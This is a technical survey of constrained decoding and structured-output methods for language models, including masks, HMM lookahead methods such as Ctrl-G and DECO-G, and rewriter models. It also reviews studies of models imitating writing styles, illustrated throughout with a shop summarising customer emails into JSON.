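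| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, no mask → mask | Free reasoning, then JSON, no mask → mask | Two-pass, no mask → mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 86.7% | 82.9% → 86.7% | 83.6% → 84.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6% → 63.4% | 68.8% → 75.8% | 72.9% → 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% → 90.9% | 89.4% → 91.4% | 88.8% → 90.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% → 91.9% | 90.4% → 93.9% | 91.1% → 92.6% |

The mask raised accuracy in every case. Reasoning freely before the JSON answer worked at least as well as reasoning inside JSON, and much better for the smallest model. These results agree with Lee and colleagues that asking for a format can lower accuracy even when enforcing it does not.

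When models could reason freely, most of the gain came from adding a known fact about the answer to the decoding rules. On the last-letters task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only the JSON format. Requiring exactly four letters raised this to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday" as its answer. With the four-letter rule, the answer became "aady". The shop could get a similar benefit by requiring five digits in an order number, but if a customer typed only four, the model would invent a fifth.

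Constraining the reasoning itself was less reliable. Making the model begin with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition from 81.9% to 84.3%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

When Llama 3 8B had to reason inside JSON, it scored 2.0% on last letters even with the mask. Kurt got 77% from a model of the same name on the same kind of question, also using JSON reasoning and a mask. The clearest difference is that Kurt's prompt included a solved example in the right format. One example may improve accuracy far more than any change to the decoder when a model can't otherwise use the fields correctly.

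### How scoring changes the result

Without the mask, Gemma scored 0%, and the parser accepted only 0.2% of its JSON replies. Its jump to 86.7% with the mask therefore does not show that its arithmetic improved. Nguyen and colleagues counted every reply that broke the format as wrong, including correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which most developers would unwrap. They argue that if such replies are acceptable, the schema should allow them.

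Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in broken formats, which accounts for much of the disagreement. Accuracy was 57.3% without a mask and 55.7% with one, so the mask seems slightly harmful. But only 55.7% of replies were valid without the mask, compared with 92.2% with it. If valid and invalid replies were equally accurate, scoring that required a valid format would have made the mask look like a large improvement, from about 32% to 51%.

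Ray's main test shows the same contrast in a single set of replies. The mask lowered the score by 8.7 points when any right answer counted, and by one point when the answer also had to be usable. In the invented example with A and B, the two ways of scoring can even give opposite results. If the invalid replies that start with A are right in content, like "repayment" for Dana's request, a lenient scorer would pass about 98% of replies without the mask and 10% with it. A strict scorer would pass 9% without the mask and 10% with it.

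Scoring methods, even lenient ones, differ in what they accept as an answer. Kurt rescored one set of plain-text replies that Tam and colleagues had recorded. A strict text pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, Tam and colleagues' language-model parser found it in 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns found it in 61%. Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points in mathematics when they scored answers with fixed rules, and 6.6 points when they used a language model that could recognize equivalent answers in different notations.

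For the shop, lenient scoring makes sense only if a second call will repair its broken records.

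## From 2025: handing the format to a small model

The second call can go to a different model from the one that wrote the answer. If asking for a format lowers accuracy, as Lee and colleagues found with open models, the shop could leave JSON out of the base model's prompt and have a small helper model handle the formatting. Some helpers adjust the base model's word choices as it writes so that the answer comes out in the required format, and others rewrite the finished answer.

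### Looking ahead with a simpler model

A mask doesn't account for how likely a valid ending is, so it can lead the model from `rep` to "replacement". FUDGE estimates that likelihood with a trained classifier, but the classifier can be wrong, and each new requirement needs new training.

GeLaTo, a method from *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023), used a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead. An HMM is a very simple language model that, at each step, is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. That state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. An HMM keeps no other information about the text, so it writes badly, but this also lets a computer add up the probabilities of all its possible endings exactly.

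The researchers trained the HMM on sample texts written by GPT-2 Large. This training doesn't use the constraint, so one HMM works for any list of required words. During generation, GeLaTo multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the HMM's estimate of the chance that the text will meet the constraint with that token. If no ending could meet it, the estimate is exactly zero and GeLaTo never picks that token. GeLaTo can therefore guarantee that the required words appear.

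*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which extends this to any constraint that a finite automaton can express, such as a length limit or a required closing phrase. In a test of writing sentences that contain several given words, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G included all the words every time, while FUDGE did so 47% of the time.

### A case with two states

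Suppose the shop requires the word "refund" in Dana's summary. The automaton needs only two states, one for before "refund" appears and one for after. The HMM also has two states. In the "problem" state it never writes "refund", and in the "request" state it writes it half the time. Before each token, the HMM stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1.

The base model has written "The customer" and has room for three more tokens. It gives "reports" a probability of 0.8 and "requests" 0.2. Suppose "reports" puts the HMM in the problem state and "requests" puts it in the request state. The software works backwards from the end. With one token left, the chances that "refund" will appear are

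b₁(problem) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

b₁(request) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

With two tokens left, they are

b₂(problem) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.1175

b₂(request) = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.6575

The bracket covers the case where the HMM is in the request state for the next token. The HMM writes "refund" as that token half the time, and otherwise has a 0.45 chance of writing it as the last token.

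| Next word | Base probability | Share with a mask | Chance of "refund" | Product | Share with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports | 0.8 | 80% | 0.1175 | 0.0940 | 42% |
| requests | 0.2 | 20% | 0.6575 | 0.1315 | 58% |

"Refund" can still follow either word, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. The model writes "reports" four times out of five, and the mask may then have to add the missing word at the end, as in "The customer reports damage refund". Zhang and colleagues saw this when they required a sentence to end with "in the park". An ordinary mask added the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

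Each step backwards uses only the results for the next position in the text, so the software never has to list the possible endings. For n tokens, an automaton with m arrows and an HMM with h hidden states, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n × m × h².

Forcing the word in at the end also requires a mask that counts the remaining tokens, which common decoders lack. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a mask that blocks any token leaving too little room for a valid ending. They also used an HMM to choose tokens in sequential Monte Carlo, the method that writes several drafts side by side. On function calls and SQL queries, this approach needed far fewer drafts to approach the correct probabilities than one using an ordinary mask.

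### A small model against GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Their HMM had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion weights, and they trained it on five million texts from the base model. The model had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, using given phrases, a set number of words, or both. People rated the quality from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints.

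| Model | Continuing: constraints met | Continuing: quality | Filling a gap: constraints met | Filling a gap: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 36% | 3.44 |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 100% | 3.67 |

The comparison put GPT-4 at an unnecessary disadvantage. Each system wrote 128 versions of every passage, and the researchers kept the most probable one. A program could instead have searched GPT-4's 128 versions for one with the right phrases and length, and would probably have found one in many of the failed cases.

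### DECO-G

Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, used the same lookahead to separate format from reasoning. Their method, DECO-G, puts only the task in the base model's prompt and gives the format to the helper. They made three changes to Ctrl-G.

The first was to the HMM's training. Ctrl-G's HMM learns from text that the base model writes without a prompt. Without one, a chat model often writes lines like "Is there something I can help you with?", which are a poor guide to how it solves a problem. Deng and colleagues instead trained their HMM on more than a million replies to 1,000 different instructions.

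DECO-G also simplifies the automaton. Its templates alternate fixed segments, such as "The final answer is", with free segments that can hold any tokens up to a length limit. An automaton that tracks every combination of lengths quickly becomes very large. For example, five free segments of one to five tokens each have 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. DECO-G merges all the paths at the start of each fixed segment, so the number of states grows only with the number of free segments times their maximum length, which here is 5 × 5 = 25.

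The last change was to skip most of the HMM's 4,096 hidden states. At any moment, the 200 most likely states hold about 98% of the probability, and DECO-G ignores the rest. This cut the time per token from 9.45 to 5.12 milliseconds. Accuracy on arithmetic changed by between −1.2 and +0.9 percentage points, depending on the base model.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The masks come from the Outlines library.

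| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a closing phrase | 82.3% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Request for JSON | 51.8% | 74.8% | 61.4% |
| Closing phrase with a mask | 81.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| JSON with a mask | 75.7% | 79.0% | 90.6% |
| Ctrl-G | 61.6% | 84.9% | 88.7% |
| DECO-G | 85.2% | 88.6% | 91.7% |

DECO-G scored highest with all three models, but the gap between 51.8% and 85.2% for Llama greatly overstates its benefit. Only 64.7% of Llama's replies to the JSON request had the right format. If the scoring counted all the others as wrong, Llama got about 80% of the correctly formatted ones right. DECO-G's format was also easier to produce, because its template required the closing phrase "The final answer is" and no JSON.

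The fairer comparison is with the plain-language request for the same phrase, which DECO-G beats by 2.9 points for Llama (about 38 of the 1,319 problems), 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 1.2 for Qwen3. Even this lead may partly reflect missing phrases. Llama left the phrase out of 3.7% of its replies, and if those all scored zero, it was right in 85.5% of the rest, slightly more often than with DECO-G. The same calculation gives 85.3% for Qwen2.5, below DECO-G's 88.6%, and 92.9% for Qwen3, above DECO-G's 91.7%. So only the Qwen2.5 result is good evidence that taking the format out of the prompt improved the reasoning. The calculation is rough, since the replies without the phrase may have been to harder problems.

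Ctrl-G did badly with Llama because its HMM pushed the model towards the closing phrase too soon. In a problem about the chance that two lottery tickets both win, Llama wrote "The final answer is 0.36" without any working. With DECO-G, it first multiplied 0.2 by 0.6 and then correctly answered 12%. Ctrl-G did better with Qwen2.5, where it beat the plain request.

Deng and colleagues set DECO-G's steering strength to 1 for Llama but had to raise it to 2 for the Qwen models, which put more of their probability on a few tokens and were harder to steer.

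The gains were smaller on tasks closer to the shop's. One task was to fill in roles such as attacker and target from a news text. On an F1 score that requires the right words in the right role, DECO-G scored 28.7 with Llama, compared with 27.3 for the plain-language request. With Qwen2.5 the scores were 25.9 and 25.5, and with Qwen3 both were 24.6. Another task was to rate news summaries from 1 to 5. With Llama, DECO-G raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.372 to 0.418, but just asking for JSON raised it to 0.411. With Qwen3, DECO-G raised it from 0.498 to 0.507.

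### Nested formats

For formats with unlimited nesting, which a finite automaton cannot describe, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, extended the lookahead to automata with a stack. Their method, PASTA-G, breaks the problem into single brackets. If a text has an open list with an open object inside it, the object must close first:

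P(both close in n tokens) = sum over u of P(object closes in u tokens) × P(list closes in the other n − u)

The full sum also runs over the hidden states the HMM could be in when the object closes. The software computes the probabilities for each type of bracket once, then combines them for any stack. On strings of brackets, PASTA-G's memory use grew linearly with length, while Ctrl-G's grew exponentially.

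Scribner and colleagues checked their probabilities against a full count, but only for strings of up to ten tokens and HMMs with two hidden states. They have not yet connected the method to a large language model, which will require handling tokens that span several grammar symbols, like the `",` in the shop's JSON.

### Tone and sentence structure

The same lookahead can steer style if the classifier that scores the style is simple enough. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses a classifier that gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights. If "hey" has a weight of 0.5, "gonna" 0.4 and every other word 1, a text containing both scores 0.2 for formality. Because the score is a product over tokens, the software can calculate its expected value over all the HMM's possible endings.

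Training a classifier for a new attribute takes seconds, and using it adds about 10% to generation time. Weng and colleagues imitated 76 characters better than with prompts, using a few hundred samples for each. However, they used small base models (GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B), and the classifier ignores word order, so it would give "good but not cheap" and "cheap but not good" the same score.

Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, controlled the grammatical structure of whole sentences. The user supplies a syntax tree with blanks in place of words. One tree called for "there", a verb, an adverb, an article and a noun, as in "There is always a chance". GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective.

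Their method also uses sequential Monte Carlo. After each word, a tagger scores how well each draft fits the tree so far. The tagger is a small addition to a language model, trained on sentences with known structure. The researchers scored the overlap between the requested and actual structures from 0 to 100:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, instruction only | 47 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 53 |
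| GPT-4, with a correct sentence in the prompt | 70 |
| GPT-2 Large alone | 12 |
| GPT-2 Large, tagger and 20 drafts | 28 |
| GPT-2 Large, tagger, word model and 6 drafts | 94 |

GPT-4 could have scored close to 100 in the third row by copying the sentence. The tagger alone helped GPT-2 only a little, because few of the drafts fitted the tree. Most of the gain came from adding a simple word model that suggests words for each part of speech. With it, Llama 3 8B also scored about 93. But the word model's narrow vocabulary made the sentences repetitive, especially with GPT-2. The method also fixes the number of words in advance, so some sentences stop before they are complete.

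### Rewriting a finished answer

Unlike these helpers, a rewriter needs only the base model's finished text, so the shop could use one with a closed model. In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services describe small models trained for this job. They used about 177,000 examples, each with a text, a schema and the finished JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 126,000 of them, and the rest came from public datasets.

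They tested the rewriters on 9,126 texts, including restaurant descriptions, biographies and software bug reports. The masks in the table come from XGrammar.

| Rewriter | Matches the schema | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt only | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with a mask | 99.3% | 90.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a mask | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained, with a mask | 96.2% | 89.6% |
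| Mistral 7B, trained | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Mistral 7B, trained, with a mask | 99.5% | 94.0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that their 7-billion-weight model beat Claude by 20 points or more on both measures. Much of that gap comes from one of the five datasets, on which Claude matched the schema only 11.8% of the time, against 77% to 98% on the others. The smaller model had also been trained on examples from three of the five datasets. On the other two, it scored 98.0% and 89.7% on content with a mask, almost the same as Qwen2.5 32B without this training but with the same mask (97.5% and 89.6%). This is still useful, because the trained model is less than a quarter of the size.

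### How rewriting changes the content

A rewriter can produce a valid record with facts in the wrong fields. One text in the *SLOT* tests described a coffee shop called Giraffe near a place called The Rice Boat, but the rewriter entered The Rice Boat as the name and Giraffe as the nearby place. In Dana's case, a similar mistake would be to record the replacement she doesn't want as her request.

Content similarity is meant to catch such errors. A small neural network rates how close each value is in meaning to the reference value in the same field. Precision is the average rating over the fields the rewriter produced, and recall is the average over the fields in the reference. Suppose a rewriter leaves out Dana's order number, gets two fields exactly right and writes a summary with a similarity of 0.7. Precision is 2.7 / 3 = 0.9 and recall is 2.7 / 4 = 0.675. The final score is their harmonic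 mean, 2 × 0.9 × 0.675 / (0.9 + 0.675) = 0.77.

This measure penalizes swapped fields but gives partial credit for any value with a related meaning, such as "replacement" where the reference has "refund". The shop needs a stricter test. A program could check that the order number in the record also appears in the email, but a person would have to compare a sample of the requests with what the customers wrote.

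The *SLOT* tests also included no answers from a base model, and rewriting those is the step that matters most here. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did little testing of texts where only part of the information belongs in the record. A long chain of reasoning is one such text, because it may mention several possible refunds before settling on one, and the rewriter has to pick the right one.

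### Rewriters behind larger models

Osmosis tested a rewriter with much stronger base models. The rewriter, Osmosis-Structure-0.6B, has 0.6 billion weights, and the company trained it by reinforcement learning on about 500,000 pairs of text and JSON. The table shows the company's own results on a large set of mathematics problems.

| Base model | Answers directly in the schema | Answers freely, then Osmosis rewrites |
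|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 15.3% | 69.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 69.4% |
| o3 | 91.1% | 94.1% |

The gains are too large to credit to the rewriter, which did not solve the problems. The schema in the company's sample code has a single field for the answer. If the tests used the same schema, the first three models had to answer without first working through the problems, while o3 reasons before it replies and so lost little. *A Small Model Just for Structured Output* (2025), a commentary on the release, suggests other causes, such as replies that failed because of their formatting. Osmosis did not report how the models scored with a reasoning field in the schema, or with the base model doing its own rewriting. Either result would help show whether the small model adds anything beyond a lower price.

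Some developers use an ordinary small model for the second call. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, lets the base model reply in plain text and has GPT-4.1 mini convert the reply to JSON.

### What each helper costs

| Helper | Preparation | Access to the base model | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G and DECO-G | one HMM per base model, from a million or more sample texts | token probabilities | on every token |
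| Syntactic tagger | one tagger per base model | token probabilities and activations | several drafts per sentence |
| SLOT and Osmosis | one small model for any base model | finished text only | a second call |

A team that switched from Llama to Qwen would need a new HMM. Deng and colleagues found that an HMM can also steer larger models from the same family, but it matches their probabilities less closely.

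DECO-G adds only about 0.5% to the base model's arithmetic, according to its paper's calculations, but the measured delay was much larger. Each token took 3.07 milliseconds without a helper and 5.12 with DECO-G, an increase of 67%. Outlines took 8.09 milliseconds and Ctrl-G 10.70. DECO-G therefore looks faster than Outlines but slower than XGrammar, whose mask adds almost no delay.

DECO-G also slows down every token of the reasoning, while a rewriter adds only the time to read the answer and write the record. For a 200-token answer, DECO-G would add about 0.41 seconds. Writing a 60-token record in a second call would take 0.18 seconds at the base model's speed, and a small model should be faster. The 0.18 seconds excludes the time to read the answer and send the text between machines.

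Most of the evidence for these helpers comes from base models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. The methods that need probabilities are hard to test on closed frontier models, and the stronger models in the Osmosis test date from 2025. Newer closed models may also gain less, since most of the recent ones Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy when required to use a format.

Large models can still fail at unfamiliar formats. Scribner and colleagues asked four open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion weights, to write a short string of correctly nested brackets. All four did worse with angle and curly brackets than with the more common round and square ones. An ordinary mask can block mismatched brackets without a trained helper.

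## From 2025: instructions, examples and helpers compared on writing style

A mask can block a mismatched bracket because a grammar defines which brackets match, but no grammar defines formal English. What makes a summary formal is how often certain words and constructions turn up together, so researchers judge style with substitutes, which measure different things:

| Judge | What it measures | Main weakness |
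|---|---|---|
| Authorship model | whether two texts seem to have the same writer | also reacts to topic |
| Style features | how often a text uses certain words, punctuation and constructions | ignores anything outside its list |
| AI-text detector | whether a text seems machine-written | not tied to any particular style |
| Language model | whether a text shows certain traits | covers only traits that are easy to name |
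| Human reader | whether a text sounds right to that person | readers often disagree |

A method can win under one judge and lose under another.

### Making code shorter

Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, compared instructions with examples by their effect on length, a part of style that a program can count. In each of 160 sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small Python program that checks tables of user activity and calculates statistics. It was then asked to revise its draft for "readability, maintainability, and error handling". A quarter of the sessions had no system prompt. The others had rules such as "Write the minimum code that works", two short sample functions, or both.

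| Guidance | Tokens in first draft | Tokens added on revision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 266 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 16% |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 17% |

Instructions cut the first draft by more than half, and examples cut it by a fifth. Examples had a larger effect when added to the instructions, removing another 32%.

Bohr concludes that instructions keep restraining a model during revision and examples do not, because drafts guided by examples alone grew by as many tokens as unguided ones. But the drafts written under instructions grew the most in proportion to their length. It is unclear which measure is better, since error handling may need a similar amount of new code in a long program and a short one. After revision, the instructed programs were still much shorter, at about 1,290 tokens with instructions alone and 890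 with both instructions and examples, compared with 2,300 with examples alone.

Rules and examples also changed different things. One rule discouraged docstrings, the explanatory notes inside code, and the share of functions and classes with one fell from nearly 100% to 38%. Examples alone left that share at nearly 100% but raised the number of functions per file from 3.2 to 4.4, probably because the model copied the small functions in them.

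The study tested one model on one task, and the rules and the examples may not have been equally strong. The rules explicitly called for brevity, while the examples were two short functions that only implied it and gave little idea of how long a whole program should be. The correctness test was also easy. Bohr ran each program on five rows of data and accepted any non-empty result file or printed statistics, so a 99% pass rate doesn't show that the shortest programs can handle bad input.

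Brevity is easy to ask for in an instruction. Examples made a much bigger difference in the *GenCtrl* experiment on levels of formality. A particular person's writing style is even harder to describe, so it is a natural test of how much examples help.

### Imitating ordinary people

Suppose a clerk at the shop writes replies that customers like, and the shop wants the model to write the same way. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of imitation with 400 everyday authors of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. For each test, GPT-4.1 summarized a real text by the author. Another model then used the summary and five other samples of the author's writing to write a new text with the same content. For comparison, some models also wrote from the summary alone.

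The researchers used four judges:

- A verifier decided whether the imitation and the real text had the same author.
- An attribution model ranked all the authors in the set, and succeeded if the right one was in its top five.
- A style profile recorded each author's habits in word choice, punctuation and grammar, and gave the distance between a text and that profile.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified the text as human or machine-written.

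The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, first without samples and then with five.

| Kind of text | Verifier accepts | Author in top five | Detector says human |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% → 97.4% | 87.7% → 92.2% | 0.4% → 20.5% |
| Email | 86.0% → 96.4% | 28.9% → 59.6% | 1.9% → 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 53.3% → 65.9% | 19.1% → 35.6% | 1.2% → 20.8% |
| Blogs | 10.4% → 21.3% | 19.6% → 44.3% | 0.8% → 18.7% |

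When given writing samples, all six models scored above 94% with the verifier on news and email, but only 17% to 21% on blogs. This doesn't show that models can imitate journalists but not bloggers, because Gemini scored 94% on news without seeing any of the journalist's writing. The high news scores may instead reflect subject matter, since the verifier compared each imitation with the article that the summary came from, and the journalists mostly covered different subjects.

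The gain from adding samples is a better measure of imitation. It was about 11 points for blogs and about 10 for email, so the samples helped both about equally, and blogs started from a much lower score. News had only six points left to gain.

The judges' results also conflict. Forum posts were easier to imitate than blogs when measured by the verifier, but harder when measured by the attribution model. In a follow-up test with three models, imitated blog posts were closer to the right author's style profile than to other profiles 83% of the time, about the same as real posts (82%), but the verifier accepted only 19% of those imitations.

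Going from two samples to ten changed little. The choice of samples mattered more, though often not as expected. When Wang and colleagues picked samples on the same topic as the new text, attribution for email fell from 69% to 36%, perhaps because such samples show less of the author's range. Samples of matching length raised the share of forum posts that GPTZero classified as human from 11% to 52%, but lowered the style-profile score from 72% to 57%. For the clerk's replies, a few samples on varied subjects seem a reasonable start, and a long collection would mostly add cost. The study had no human raters.

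### Newer models, one of which copied

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models from late 2025 three product reviews by the same person and asked for a review of a different kind of product, so that shared content would not help. Out of more than 2,000 Amazon reviewers, they chose the 100 whose own reviews were most consistent in style, which should have made the task easier.

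They judged imitations with LUAR, an authorship model that turns each text into a vector so that texts by the same person lie close together. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for reviews by different people. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.265 of the samples.

| Model | Samples and a short request | Samples, style guidance and a ban on copying |
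|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the short request, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, while two sets of real reviews by the same people had only 58 such matches. The ban on copying lowered Gemini's count only to 690. In other cases it changed a few words. For example, a complaint about convincing Fitbit to add a feature became one about convincing "the developers".

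The ban cut Grok's exact matches from 38 to 2, but its average distance from the samples rose from 0.447 to 0.532, so some of its earlier resemblance may have come from reused phrases. Reusing phrases can be a legitimate part of imitating a writer, because people repeat themselves too. Most of the models reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did. The shop would probably be happy for the model to reuse its clerk's stock phrases, as long as it didn't copy details from another customer's case.

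For the other five models, the longer prompt changed the average distance by less than 0.02. Written guidance therefore added little beyond what the samples provided, unlike in Bohr's experiment, where the user could say exactly what to leave out. The models matched a reviewer's style more closely when that reviewer's own reviews were more alike, and this pattern was statistically clear for every model except DeepSeek. Reviewers with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to match.

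### Why the judges disagree

Writing samples can change a model's style even when the success rate measured by an authorship model is zero. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, had Qwen3 32B write 1,000 texts in the styles of 50 bloggers. Each prompt contained a summary of the content, either alone or with five samples of the blogger's writing, a written style profile, or samples contrasted with other bloggers' posts.

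Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on LUAR similarity, where higher means more similar, and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. All four methods scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so their imitations were less similar to the target blogger's posts than other bloggers' posts were, presumably because Qwen's writing has habits that no blogger shares.

Sawant then compared the generated texts with each other. LUAR scored two texts imitating the same blogger as more similar than two texts imitating different bloggers about 92% of the time. The prompts had therefore changed the style considerably, but not enough to hide Qwen's usual style.

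A second judge, the language model GLM-4 32B, read each blogger's posts, wrote five yes/no questions about their style and applied them to the imitations. It found a clear winner:

| Text | Traits present | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 38% | 0.484 |
| Five samples | 43% | 0.508 |
| Written style profile | 54% | 0.502 |
| The blogger's own posts | 43% | 0.756 |

Texts written with the style profile scored higher than the bloggers' own writing, so the questions can't be a reliable measure of resemblance to the blogger. A language model had written both the profile and the questions after reading the same author's posts, so the test rewarded texts that followed a language model's description. The questions were also unstable. When GLM-4 listed one blogger's traits twice, the lists had an average overlap of only 0.22, where 1 means identical.

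Across the 1,000 texts, the correlations between LUAR, the trait questions and a count of common words such as "the" and "of" were all below 0.07. Sawant takes this as proof that the three measure different things. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation, since five yes/no questions make a crude scale and a single post is a small sample for LUAR.

Sawant recommends LUAR, an authorship model, as the main judge. That makes sense for forensic work, but the shop's customers don't read text the way LUAR does. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini and rated the results as true to their own style even when LUAR still found traces of the language model.

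### Kinds of writing

The shop's database summaries need to suit a situation rather than sound like a certain person. Linguists call the variety of language used in a particular situation a register. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models with human writers in five registers: conversation, academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news. A program counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, in each text, and the researchers compared collections of 600 texts rather than individual texts.

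Their measure of distance starts from a similarity between pairs of texts, which is 1 when the feature counts are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge:

distance² = average similarity of human pairs + average similarity of model pairs − 2 × average similarity of mixed pairs

If human pairs average 0.50, model pairs 0.60 and mixed pairs 0.45, the result is 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. The result is close to zero only when the two collections have the same mix of features, so a model that writes 600 plausible but nearly identical news stories will still score badly.

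Two collections of human texts almost always came within 0.0025 of each other. No model came that close to the human texts in any register, whether it was given only a description of the situation or up to three human examples. The examples usually helped a little. They helped Llama 3.1 8B a lot with stories and news, where it had started far from the human texts, but in conversation it did better with one example than with two or three.

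Larger models did not consistently write more like people. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, ahead of models with 70 billion. Nearly all the models used longer words, more clauses with "-ing" verbs and more nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "replacement" from "replace", than people did. These features may go unnoticed in a formal summary, but they would make a friendly reply to Dana sound stiff. Nieth and colleagues did not test whether an instruction to avoid them would help.

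### What readers notice

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people to judge imitations of 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received 20 excerpts of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what to write. Writers from leading American creative writing programs worked from the same material. For 30 living authors, the researchers also retrained GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

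Readers saw an imitation written by a human and one written by a machine side by side, without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 experts from the same writing programs and 516 general readers with college degrees. The table shows how often they chose the machine's version.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Retrained GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
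| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The figures for prompted models are converted from the paper's odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, so it equals the square of the odds of choosing the machine. The experts' odds ratio of 0.16 for style therefore means that they chose the human about five times for every two times they chose the machine, not about six times for every one.

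General readers hardly agreed with each other about the style of the prompted imitations. Their agreement was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their 51% may therefore mean that they couldn't tell which version was closer, not that the two were equally close.

Prompting a model with twenty excerpts and a careful description didn't satisfy experts, but retraining it did. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts as machine-written and 3% of those from the retrained models. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the experts' dislike to clichés, which were common in the prompted texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a second analysis of the same experiment, also finds that retraining changed experts' preferences more than general readers'.

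The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the prompted texts came from three models and 50 authors, and the retrained ones from one model and 30 authors. All three models are also old, so a current model might need less help. But the result suggests that the imitations fell short because of the prompts, not because of a basic limit of language models. The shop's summaries are one sentence long and its own staff read them, so the general readers' judgment is probably more relevant to it.

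### A helper that writes the style prompt

If samples leave out part of a style and people struggle to describe it, a small model could write the description. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) trained a helper to turn a style vector, similar to LUAR's, into written instructions.

They first had GPT-4o list style features, and kept 1,010, such as "Use short, punchy words". Three language models then answered 300,000 real questions from sites like Reddit under random combinations of up to ten features. This gave 1.8 million texts for which the researchers knew the exact style instructions. For each text, the helper works in three steps:

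1. A style model converts the text into a vector.
2. A small trained network converts the vector into 20 artificial tokens.
3. An unmodified language model, Ministral 8B, reads these tokens and writes the instructions.

Training adjusts only the small network, until the instructions match those that produced the text. A typical result lists three features: comparative adjectives, little supporting explanation, and antithesis (contrasting phrases set side by side).

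To test the helper, the researchers had Ministral 8B answer a new question, either under the helper's instructions or with a sample text and a request to imitate it. They measured the distance between the style vectors of the answer and the sample. Compared with the request to imitate, the helper's instructions brought the answer 12.9% closer to the sample when a language model had written the sample, and 26.1% closer when a person had. The result for human-written samples is more impressive because the helper had trained only on machine-written text.

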